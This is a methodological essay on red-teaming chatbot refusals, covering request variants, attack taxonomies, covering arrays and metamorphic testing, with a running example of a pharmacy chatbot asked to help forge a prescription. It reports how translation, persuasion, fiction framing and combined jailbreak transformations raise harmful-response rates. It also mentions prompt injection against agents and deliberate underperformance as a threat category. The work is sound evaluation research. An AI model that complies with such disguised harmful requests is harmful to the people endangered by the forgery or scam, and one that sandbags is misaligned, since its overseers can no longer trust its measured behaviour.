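A variant belongs on the list only if it is still the same request, but a transformation can preserve only the wording, only the meaning or only the harm.

| Variant of a request for help forging a prescription | Same wording? | Same meaning? | Same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate Swahili translation | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request to correct the grammar of the original sentence | Yes, with an instruction added | No | No |
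| A question about how pharmacists spot forgeries | Mostly | No | Usually much less |
| The original request, in a country that sells the medicine without a prescription | Yes | Yes | Less |

For a test of refusals, harm matters most because it is the reason the chatbot should refuse. Harm is hard to judge directly, so researchers usually check meaning instead. Yang and colleagues require every variant to keep the seed's risky subject, action, target and "judgment direction". The last condition excludes the question about spotting forgeries, which has the same subject as the original request but the opposite aim. *DARWIN* (2026) uses a model to check whether each rewritten request has the same intent and, separately, whether it still deserves the same safety label. The model also drops any rewrite that has become vague or gained a new goal.

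The grammar example is less simple than the table suggests. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) rejects variants that keep the sensitive words but change the task to a harmless one, such as grammar correction. Yang and colleagues, however, count a faithful translation or paraphrase of harmful text as an unsafe response, because it repeats the harmful content. Both rules make sense if the tester considers what the chatbot would return. Correcting the grammar of a one-sentence request for help with forgery gives the user nothing useful, but polishing a full set of forgery instructions gives them something they can use.

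Translation can also remove the threat from a request. Someone might ask a chatbot to write a note telling a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to the shop. English speakers recognise this as a threat, but a literal translation may sound like sympathy. A model that complies with the translated request hasn't necessarily failed, and a refusal wouldn't show that it can recognise threats in that language.

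For *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma et al., 2026), fluent students checked and corrected machine translations of 280 English prompts into five Indian languages. The average rate of harmful responses from three models rose from 4.7% in English to 22.0% in Gujarati. In Kannada, more than half of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful. One model, asked in Kannada about writing a scam email, replied with facts about the Kannada language. The students had checked the translation, so the model probably misunderstood the request rather than being given a mistranslated one.

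Such checks still depend on judgement. Government testers produced 6,000 translated prompts in a joint exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on it, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists subjectivity in the translations and the grading among the exercise's limitations.

A customer's stated profession can change the correct answer, depending on the rule being tested. The pharmacy's rule against helping with forgery has no exceptions, so a customer who claims to be a doctor is still making the same request. But a question about the highest safe dose of a strong painkiller may be routine from a nurse and worrying from someone else, and the chatbot usually can't check who is asking. Yang and colleagues treat professional roles as a transformation, which is right when the rule applies to everyone equally. If the rule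 allows professionals more, the tester should write a separate seed request for the stated profession.

A request for fiction can be harmless or harmful. A chatbot can write a scene in which a character forges a prescription without describing a usable method. But if the user wants the character to explain every step, the user is asking for the method in the form of a story. A tester who lists "fiction" as a level without specifying which kind of request it covers will mix harmless requests with harmful ones.

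Zhou, Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge how often their transformations kept the original intent. The rate was 94.1% for mixed-language requests, 93.8% for translations and 91.9% for paraphrases, but only 82.4% for indirect questions, some of which had become abstract and harmless. About 65 of the 370 indirect questions had therefore lost the seed request's intent, but a simple coverage count would still include them. These figures are approximate because the same model also judged the responses. Removing the altered requests hardly changed the study's main results.

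Chaining transformations makes the drift in intent worse. If each step keeps the intent 94% of the time, independently of the others, about 78% of variants still make the original request after four steps (0.94⁴). A tester who allows long chains has to compare the final text with the seed, because checking each step only against the previous one could miss a gradual change.

### How the unit sets the score

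In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks tried to measure how much of the known range of attacks the main public tests cover. They used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers, merged duplicates to get 2,521 groups of attacks, and sorted the groups into 507 categories. Published attacks fall into 401 of these categories. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

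They then placed the categories in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's goals and six columns for the kinds of defence the attack gets around. The table shows how many categories are in each cell and which of three tests cover it. HarmBench (H) tests whether models produce harmful output, while InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read.

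| Attacker's goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and sound | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Misuse of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Leaked information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, though Iyer and colleagues write that the three tests have no cells in common. Together the three tests cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more tests that the researchers examined added no new cells.

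Those six cells contain 409 of the 507 categories, so the three tests' coverage weighted by category is about 81%. The same tests address 75% of the rows (three of the four goals) and 83% of the columns. Leaving out two of HarmBench's cells, which are only partly covered, reduces the cell count to 4 of 24, or 17%.

Even the 81% figure overstates coverage, because it counts every category in a cell as covered once a test reaches the cell. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 categories. Even if each method belonged to a different category, HarmBench would cover at most 5% of them.

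Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count because tests score higher on the category count when they cover whatever researchers have studied most. Attacks that disrupt a service account for only 27 categories, perhaps because few people have looked for them, yet they could do a lot of damage. The objection is good, but the cell count is also biased. It gives a cell with 125 categories the same weight as an empty one, and one of the six covered cells is empty. Neither count reflects how much harm an attack could do or how often it happens.

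The right unit also depends on the purpose of the test. The pharmacy wants to know whether its chatbot will help with forgery, so only the top row matters to it. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in that row, or 67%, and those cells contain 97% of the row's categories. A regulator worried about agents that handle customers' money would care more about the second and third rows, where HarmBench covers no cells.

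Before counting attacks, a tester has to decide which ones are the same. One well-known automated method for finding text that weakens refusals appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. A tester who listed attacks by name could run only that method and claim to have covered 29 attacks. A tester could also make the opposite mistake and count different attacks as one, since a single category for altered images contained 126 different attacks.

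A finer list of transformations makes it harder to agree on what a test has covered. When two experts independently sorted 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86% of them but the same category, which is a finer division, for only 70%.

The list also goes out of date. Since 2024, about 18% of the attacks mentioned in each half-year's papers have been new, and the share was 20.4% in the first half of 2026. Iyer and colleagues describe the new attacks as extending the taxonomy. However, they count an attack as new when a paper presents it as its own contribution, and many such attacks fit existing categories. The category for altered images alone includes 40 of them. The share that would need a new category is therefore probably well below 18%.

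The audit has other limits. In 13 papers an expert checked by hand, the model found 76 of 85 attacks, and the nine it missed were all lesser known, so the count of new attacks may be too low. The papers were all in English and came from one database with no published selection rules. That database contained only eight of 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the techniques in the missing papers appeared elsewhere in the collection. Companies' private tests may also cover cells that the public ones leave empty. These problems could change many of the category counts, but the 25% is less likely to change because the researchers placed the tests in the grid by reading their documentation.

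### Coarse scores and long lists of factors

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a much coarser unit. They divide threats into six categories, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. Their coverage score is the share of categories in which at least one prompt produced a failure above a set threshold:

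C = (1/6) × (number of categories with at least one detected failure)

The score helps show when a search has become too narrow. In one run without a coverage requirement, the program found 44 failures, all in two of the six categories. With the requirement, it found 47 failures across all six.

The score has a serious flaw as evidence of thorough testing, though, because it counts only the categories in which the model failed. A model that never failed would score zero however many prompts it received, while a model with one failure in each category would score 100%. A better version would count every category the testers tried, whatever the results.

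O'Brien's guide goes to the other extreme, with separate lists of factors for the users, their prompts, the documents the system uses, the document collection as a whole, and the answers. The eight prompt factors include jargon, typos, false assumptions and requests for forbidden information. The 18 document factors include file type, the quality of scanned text and whether a newer document has replaced the old one. O'Brien also advises testers to get a diagram of the system, because they may find more factors by looking at each component and each connection between components.

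Lists like these let a second tester see what the first one varied and repeat it, but they produce too many combinations to test in full. If each of the 26 prompt and document factors had only two levels, there would be 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. O'Brien acknowledges that the number quickly becomes infeasible and tells testers to prioritise by how people will use the system, what stakeholders need and what resources are available. The lists are also mainly about whether a system does its job well, so someone testing refusals would need to add factors such as the stated purpose.

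### What a declaration should contain

A tester can't make the list complete, but can make it clear enough for readers to recalculate the coverage figure or object to the choices behind it. The pharmacy's declaration might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Factors and levels | The five factors and 20 levels in the pharmacy's original table |
| Combination rule | One level of each factor, with translation after all other changes to the text |
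| Sameness rule | The variant still asks for help making a false prescription, and a fluent speaker has checked each translation |
| Excluded as impossible | Images and sound, because the chatbot accepts only text |
| Excluded as rare | French, because few customers write in it |
| Excluded for cost | Conversations longer than ten messages |
| Date and version | The day the tester fixed the list, and the versions of the model and filter |

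The reason for each exclusion matters because some exclusions leave more risk than others. Leaving out images adds no risk while the chatbot can't receive them. Leaving out French is reasonable in a test of everyday use but hard to defend in a test of deliberate attacks, since an attacker can pick any language. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests covering a wider range of languages in tests of attacks. It suggests testing some languages in depth and others more lightly, according to factors such as the number of speakers, the script and known threats.

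The tester should date the declaration before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily drop Swahili after the Swahili tests go badly and then report full coverage of what remains. Readers can also use the date to judge when the list needs review. O'Brien recommends repeating tests whenever the system changes, but a list can become outdated even if the system stays the same. Iyer and colleagues counted 357 attacks presented as new in papers from the first half of 2026 alone.

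## Covering combinations of transformations

Few testers have the resources to send all 1,024 of the pharmacy's variants for every seed request, and they may not need to. If a failure depends on only two features of a request, such as its language and its format, the other three don't matter, so each test can check several pairs at once. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, uses this to choose a small set of tests.

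### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

A pair is one level from each of two factors, such as Swahili and email. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose a level of each, so the pharmacy has 160 pairs. Each variant has one level of every factor, so it contains 10 pairs. Sixteen variants could cover all 160 pairs, but only if no pair appeared twice.

The table below shows 16 variants that achieve this. The row gives the language, the column gives the writing style, and each cell gives the stated purpose, the format and the place in the conversation.

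| | Plain | Formal | Chatty | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | none, question, first | curiosity, list, tenth | schoolwork, email, third | work, paragraph, sixth |
| Spanish | curiosity, paragraph, third | none, email, sixth | work, list, first | schoolwork, question, tenth |
| Hindi | schoolwork, list, sixth | work, question, third | none, paragraph, tenth | curiosity, email, first |
| Swahili | work, email, tenth | schoolwork, paragraph, first | curiosity, question, sixth | none, list, third |

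Email, for example, appears once in every row and every column, once with each purpose and once in each place.

A t-way combination consists of one level for each of t factors, and the t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all such combinations that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage for a chosen t, so these 16 tests form a covering array for t = 2. If k factors have v levels each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ t-way combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. A covering array needs at least vᵗ tests, because any t factors have vᵗ combinations of levels and each test contains only one of them. The pharmacy's five factors allow arrays of this minimum size.

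| Combinations | Total number | Tests needed to cover all | Share covered by the 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 160 | 16 | 100% |
| Triples | 640 | 64 | 25% |
| Fours | 1,280 | 256 | 6.25% |
| Full variants | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.6% |

The 16 tests cover every pair but only a quarter of the triples. The only Swahili email among them gives work as its purpose. If the chatbot failed only on Swahili emails that give schoolwork as their purpose, it would pass all 16 tests. A claim of 100% coverage therefore means little unless the tester also gives the value of t.

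Most real arrays are larger than the minimum. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ full combinations. Covering every combination of values for any two inputs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that does so. For any four inputs, the minimum is 10,000 tests, and they estimate 20,000 in practice. However, the number of tests grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. If each of the 26 prompt and document factors in O'Brien's guide had only two levels, eight tests would cover every pair.

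Testers can also measure the t-way coverage of tests chosen by another method. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example with four yes-or-no factors and four tests. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, but for one pair of factors they contain only two of the four combinations. Because the overall percentage doesn't show this gap, the draft also reports the lowest coverage for any group of t factors.

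Experts who choose tests by judgement tend to miss combinations. The NIST draft describes a set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software that missed some pairs. In an analysis it cites, tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six. A red team that writes its own prompts may leave similar gaps, which it could find by labelling each prompt with its levels and counting the combinations that appear.

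### Failures that happen only sometimes

A covering array includes every combination at least once. That is enough for a program that always fails on a bad pair, but a chatbot may fail on it only sometimes. Suppose Swahili emails lead the pharmacy's chatbot to help with the forgery in 10% of runs. One run would probably miss the problem. If runs are independent (see "How much a test with no failures proves"), the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at n = 29. The tester doesn't know which pair is bad, so every test needs 29 runs, and 16 tests become 464 runs per seed request. If the bad pair causes failure in only 1% of runs, each test needs 299 runs, or 4,784 in total.

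It is better to use 464 runs on 29 different arrays of 16 tests than to repeat the same 16 tests 29 times. The 1,024 variants divide into 64 separate arrays of 16, each of which covers all 160 pairs, so running 29 of these arrays once each still tests every pair 29 times. It also covers many more triples with the same number of runs, since four suitably chosen arrays cover all 640.

Variety also helps against masking, where one feature hides the effect of others. In the table of 16 tests, the only Swahili request sent as the third message is terse. If the chatbot refuses every terse request, that test passes however the chatbot treats other Swahili requests in third place, yet the pairing of Swahili with third place counts as covered. In 29 different arrays, the same pair appears with 29 different settings of the other three factors, and on average only a quarter of those are terse.

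### Evidence from ordinary software

The case for testing small combinations comes from studies of what triggered failures in ordinary programs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the conditions needed to reproduce a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies. One had examined 15 years of US medical device recalls. In the 109 recalls with enough detail, testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. Another study covered early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of their failures, and none needed more than six. For Apache, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*,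 a single value triggered about 40% of failures and two values another 30%, while combinations of up to three accounted for almost 90%.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian security research centre, presents later data from MySQL, Apache and other programs, and again no failure needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", though it is not guaranteed to find every defect.

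The data are less complete than this summary suggests. The medical study left out 233 of its 342 recalls because the reports lacked detail, and complicated failures may be harder to describe. All such studies also count only failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once might stay hidden for years, so its absence from the reports is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence from its six studies "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of them used planted errors.

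Testing only pairs has also missed many bugs in some systems. When engineers tested planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing pairs exposed more than 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to need more factors to trigger them. This matters for chatbots because their failures are often hard to reproduce.

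Following NIST's advice would save the pharmacy fairly little. Covering every four-way combination takes 256 tests, a quarter of the full list, and covering all five-way combinations means sending every variant. Covering arrays save much more when there are many factors, as in Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's device, where 20,000 tests would replace 10²⁰.

### Comparing the tests with real use

Full coverage of a declared list does not show whether customers' requests resemble the list. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Reliability Through Combinatorial Coverage Measures*, argue that testers also need to measure how well their tests represent the inputs a system will receive. NIST's measure of the difference in coverage does this by comparing two sets of combinations. If U is the set of combinations that appear in real use and T is the set that appears in the tests, the share of used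 combinations that the tester never tried is

|U \ T| / |U|

where U \ T contains everything in U that is not in T.

Suppose the pharmacy's logs contain all 160 declared pairs and also some messages in French. French can appear with four levels of each of the other four factors, which adds 16 pairs. If all of them occur, the difference is 16/176, or about 9%, even though the pharmacy can correctly report full coverage of the declared pairs. The pharmacy can use this measure to find which pairs to add, but not to judge how much they matter, because a pair counts the same whether it occurs once a year or a thousand times a day.

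Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for the US nuclear regulator, applies the measure to programs that look for aeroplanes in satellite images. A program trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. Each image had 12 features, each divided into three ranges, and missing pairs of values may explain the difference. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. Kuhn explained this single case after the fact, so it doesn't establish that the measure can predict such drops in performance.

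Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker use the same subtraction to find the cause of a failure. In an ordinary program, a tester can list the combinations in the failing tests and remove any that also appear in a passing test. For a chatbot, this would often remove the combination that caused the failure, since a pair that causes failure in 10% of the runs that contain it also appears in many passing runs. The NIST draft allows for this with a threshold, treating a combination as suspect if it is sufficiently more common among failures than among passes. In the pharmacy's 464 runs, such a pair would appear in about three failing runs and 26 passing ones, which is every failure but only about 6% of the passes.

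The choice of arrays also affects how easily the tester can identify the bad pair. If the tester has repeated the same 16 tests, all three failures come from a single test, and any of its ten pairs could be the cause. If the tester has used 29 different arrays, the three failing requests share the bad pair and usually little else.

A covering array also gives a poor estimate of how often a system fails in normal use, because it gives rare levels such as Swahili as much weight as common ones. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with a program that detects objects in images. As the tests went from covering pairs to triples to sets of four, they resembled the program's training data less. The paper concludes that such tests will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

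### A grid of harmful requests

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, January 2025) tests the safety of language models on every combination of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five types of persuasion, which gives 420 combinations. Another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote three prompts for each combination, or 1,260 in total, and also judged the responses. In a separate check on 706 responses that people had labelled, its judgements were about 93% accurate.

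The researchers sent the prompts to seven models and compared the results with those from 1,260 prompts in an existing collection. With the same number of prompts, ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe responses. Writing style made a large difference, but no type of persuasion stood out.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from covering the grid. To help GPT-3.5 write the prompts, the researchers gave it 20 examples per category that had already produced unsafe responses, which could have made its prompts more effective regardless of style. GPT-3.5 also wrote a new prompt for each cell instead of altering a shared seed request, so two cells may differ in what the user asks for as well as in style.

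ASTRAL can select a smaller set of prompts that covers only the pairs, but the experiment used the full grid. Covering all pairs would take just 84 prompts, one for each of the 14 × 6 combinations of category and style, with the types of persuasion spread carefully among them. The extra prompts were still useful because Ugarte and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and the grid repeated each combination of category and style in 15 prompts. If such a combination caused failure 10% of the time, the experiment had a 79% chance of revealing it. At the same failure rate, the chance was 27% for a failure that needed a particular category, style and type of persuasion together, because only three prompts covered each such combination.

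Members of the same team later used ASTRAL to test an early version of OpenAI's o3-mini before its release. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report sending the model 3,780 prompts from three earlier sets and 6,300 new ones. The new set had 15 prompts per cell, which raises the chance of catching a three-feature failure of the same kind from 27% to 79%. The researchers checked the responses that the judge had marked as unsafe or uncertain, and confirmed that 87 of all 10,080 responses were unsafe. More than half of the unsafe responses to the new prompts concerned politics and other controversial topics, where the researchers noted that their own cultural views could affect the verdict.

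OpenAI's system rejected 4,491 of the prompts, or 45%, for breaking its usage policy, apparently before they reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe responses. That makes sense for a test of the whole system, but it doesn't show how the model itself would have responded to those prompts. The 87 failures were 0.9% of all prompts and 1.6% of the 5,589 that seem to have reached the model. The researchers were unsure whether the released version would have the same filter and recommended running the blocked prompts again if it did not. They also didn't check the responses that the judge had marked as safe, so they may have undercounted the failures.

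All the models in both studies are now old. The seven in the first study include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3; o3-mini dates from early 2025. The test designs are still useful, but the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Reordered answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, a study led from Virginia Tech, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the same four options appeared in a different order. Four options have 24 possible orders. To test fewer, the researchers used a sequence covering array, which is a set of sequences in which any t items appear in every possible order, though not necessarily next to each other. There are four ways to choose three options, and each three can appear in six orders, which makes 24 ordered triples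 to cover. Each full sequence contains four of these triples, and six sequences are enough to cover them all.

The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, also an old model now, on eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. A question counted as a failure if at least one of the six reorderings changed which option the model chose.

| Subject | Correct in the original order | Questions whose answer changed |
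|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63% |
| Computer science | 54% | 79% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% |

For four of the subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 possible reorderings. The six orders detected between 78% and 100% of the questions that the full set detected, such as 63 of 70 in business ethics. This is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but the study didn't compare it with six orders chosen at random. Any six orders might have done nearly as well, because a model that is guessing will change its answer under almost any reordering. The algebra result looks much like guessing, which would give 25% correct with four options.

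The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question when the options stayed in the same order, so reordering did not cause all of the changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that designers of covering arrays usually assume that software behaves the same way every time. They call the number of times each combination must appear the index, λ, which is normally 1. They conclude that tests of language models may need a higher λ but leave open how high. The pharmacy's calculation gives λ = 29 for a failure that occurs in 10% of runs.

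### Whether language models fail on few factors

The interaction rule has a plausible cause in ordinary software. SBA Research's tutorial observes that the number of factors involved in failures resembles the number of conditions in the branches of program code. If a programmer writes a branch for when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, a mistake in it can cause a failure that occurs only when both conditions hold. Programmers rarely write branches with eight conditions. A language model has no such branches for particular requests, so this reason to expect few factors doesn't apply to it.

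Some evidence suggests that many AI safety failures require only one or two factors. In the test by Yang and colleagues, single transformations made unsafe responses much more common. Marx and Dunaiski found an example of two factors acting together, in which language affected harmful output only in longer conversations. But researchers who change one or two features at a time can't discover failures that require four. Neither the ASTRAL studies nor the Virginia Tech study counted how many factors each failure required.

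A tester could find out directly by running every variant in a small space many times and looking for the smallest combination of transformations that reproduces each failure. For the pharmacy, running each of the 1,024 variants 29 times would take 29,696 runs per seed request, which is feasible for an automated test of a few requests.

The answer may be less clear-cut than for ordinary software, because a model's chance of failure can rise gradually. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and each of five unfavourable features makes failure five times as likely. With all five features, it fails in 31% of runs, although no single feature or pair is responsible. With only two, it fails in 0.25%, and a tester would need about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A test with 29 runs per pair would probably find nothing. However, the failure rate would rise with each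 added feature, so a tester with enough runs could notice the trend before reaching the worst combination, whereas an ordinary program may show no such trend.

The factors are also much less well defined for a language model. A microwave's power setting has a few fixed values, while a "formal" request can be worded in countless ways. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their argument for near-exhaustive testing to software that takes a small set of discrete input values and doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A chatbot meets neither condition, since every message in a long conversation can affect the next response. The pharmacy's fifth factor records only where the request appears, not what the earlier messages said.

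Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested 132 ordered pairs of transformations on three older models. They found that few pairs worked better than either transformation alone, that order mattered, and that no pair consistently did better on all three models. A tester therefore can't use one model's results to decide which pairs to skip on another.

### When the order of transformations matters

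An ordinary covering array lists the features of a variant but not the order in which the tester introduced them. Order doesn't matter for some factors, such as place in the conversation, but it can change the text when one rewriting step follows another. The pharmacy's declaration puts translation last, so the results apply only to that order. To test other orders, the tester could add order as a sixth factor, with levels such as "translation first" and "translation last".

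Sequence covering arrays need fewer tests, but they suit answer options better than rewriting steps. Two sequences are enough to put every pair of 12 items in both orders, because the second can reverse the first. Each sequence includes all 12 items. This works for answer options, since every question shows all its options anyway, but a request that has gone through 12 rewriting steps may no longer have the same meaning. At the 94% success rate per step assumed earlier, only 48% of the resulting texts would still be valid variants.

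Shorter chains preserve the intent better but cover less. Testing twelve transformations two at a time takes 12 × 11 = 132 tests, one for each ordered pair. At 29 runs per test, that is 3,828 runs per seed request. The tester also has to inspect the final text, because the second step may undo the first. If one step makes a request formal and the next makes it chatty, the result doesn't test the combination, even if the test log lists both.

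### Covering kinds of response

Another approach, "reverse n-wise output testing", starts from the responses. The tester lists features that a response can have, then searches for requests that produce every combination of values for any n of them. The pharmacy's tester might record whether the chatbot refuses, helps partly or helps fully, which of the four languages it uses, and whether the response is short or long. These three features have 12 + 6 + 8 = 26 pairs of values.

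Listing output combinations lets the tester look directly at the behaviour that matters. A set of 16 requests that covers every input pair may produce 16 nearly identical refusals in English, and the tester would not learn how the chatbot refuses in Swahili. A list of output combinations would reveal that gap. It could also help the tester check the judge, which may recognise a short refusal in English but misclassify a long one in Hindi.

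As a measure of safety, though, output coverage has the same flaw as Wei, Chen and colleagues' score, which counts only categories in which a model has failed. Twelve of the pharmacy's 26 output pairs include partial or full help with a forgery, so a chatbot that always refuses can reach at most 14 pairs, or 54%, while an unsafe one can reach 100%. The tester could count only the 14 pairs that involve refusals or combine language and length, and treat the other 12 as targets for a search. Failing to reach them would be as ambiguous as a red-team evaluation that finds nothing.

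## Checking how the answer should change when the request changes

After choosing which requests to send, a tester still needs a way to tell which responses are failures. Software engineers call this an oracle, and they call the lack of a reliable or practical one the oracle problem.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the program returns a distance of 34, it is hard to check that a large network has no shorter route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance in the opposite direction must also be 34. If the program returns a different number for the reverse route, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even without knowing the right distance.

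They also wanted testers to learn more from tests that pass. In another example, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. Searching for its neighbours, 18 and 40, reveals the fault, because the program reports that neither is in the list. In a safety test, a refusal can likewise be a starting point for further tests.

### What a metamorphic relation is

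A metamorphic relation states how a program's outputs should be related when its inputs are related in a given way. Call the original input x the source input, the new input x′ the follow-up input, and the program f. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication, which for two inputs is

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

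For the route program, R_in is true when x′ is x with the start and end swapped, and R_out is true when the two distances are equal. A pair violates the relation if R_in is true and R_out is false. In a refusal test, the source input is usually a seed request and the follow-up is one of its variants. But some useful follow-ups change what the user is asking for, so they are not variants in the sense defined earlier.

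*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, stresses that satisfying a relation is necessary for correctness. A violation shows that something is wrong, but two answers can satisfy the relation and both be wrong. Its example is a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "good" to "excellent" should leave the label the same. If the program gave a score instead, the score could rightly go up, so R_out has to suit the kind of output.

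A chatbot can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot helps with a forgery in 10% of runs, whether the request is in English or Swahili. Language makes no difference, but a tester who runs each version once will get different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). It is better to state the relation in terms of p(x), the probability that the chatbot helps with request x, and to estimate p(x) from repeated runs.

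### Three relations for refusals

| Change to the request | Expected effect on the chance of help |
|---|---|
| Translate it into Swahili | Stays the same: p(x′) = p(x) |
| Add evidence of harmful intent | Does not rise: p(x′) ≤ p(x) |
| Remove what makes it harmful | Rises: p(x′) > p(x) |

Each of these can mislead a tester. Suppose the chatbot helps with a forgery in English and refuses the same request in Swahili. The pair violates the translation relation, but the Swahili response is the right one. The tester has found a real fault and would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot is less safe in Swahili. (This assumes that the translation is still the same request, as discussed in "Defining the set of transformations to be covered".)

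For added evidence of intent, the source could be a question about how pharmacists check that a prescription is genuine. If the customer adds that they want to get a fake one past the pharmacist, the chatbot must not become more likely to give a helpful answer. But if the customer adds instead that they used a fake prescription last year and want to own up, the chatbot has a reason to say more, for example about whom to contact. A tester who generates evidence of intent by adding sentences with the word "fake" would wrongly record that fuller answer as a violation.

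For the last relation, the source could be "Write a letter in my doctor's name prescribing a strong painkiller". A suitable follow-up is "Write a letter asking my doctor about a strong painkiller", which the chatbot should help with. Deleting "in my doctor's name" would not work, because the customer would still be asking for a false prescription and the chatbot should refuse both versions. The tester has to check that the chatbot should answer the follow-up, not only that a harmful detail has been removed.

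### False alarms

Cho and colleagues tested how well such relations work on language models. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 of them. They implemented 36 of these relations and ran 561,267 test groups, each a source input and its follow-ups, on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things in a text.

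On average, 18% of the groups violated their relation, and the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests, and all three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about the safety of current chatbots. The results on false alarms are more useful because the same causes arise in safety tests.

The researchers read 967 of the violations and judged that 62% were real faults. They had sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software used in the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

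The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question unclear. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model might describe the relationship between Charles I and Charles II as "son" in one response and "successor" in another, and the software would report a violation although both are correct. Ordinary mathematical relations avoid these problems. When checking that x² = (−x)², for example, a tester can both produce −x and compare the results exactly.

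Repeating a test removes some false alarms but not others. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind 99,099 violations nine times, and 28% of the violations recurred in all ten runs. Among those they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations. Resending a garbled question doesn't correct it, so someone has to read the follow-up inputs.

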